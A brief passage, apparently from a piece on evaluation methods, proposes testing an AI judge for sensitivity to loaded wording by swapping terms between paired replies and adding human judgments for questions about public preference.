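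Developers can check for both errors at modest cost. They could give the judge the same pair of replies twice, swapping the loaded terms between the replies the second time, and count how often its preference switches with the terms. For questions about what the public wants, they would also need people to judge a sample of the pairs in each version, for the same reason that rectification needs human answers to both wordings.
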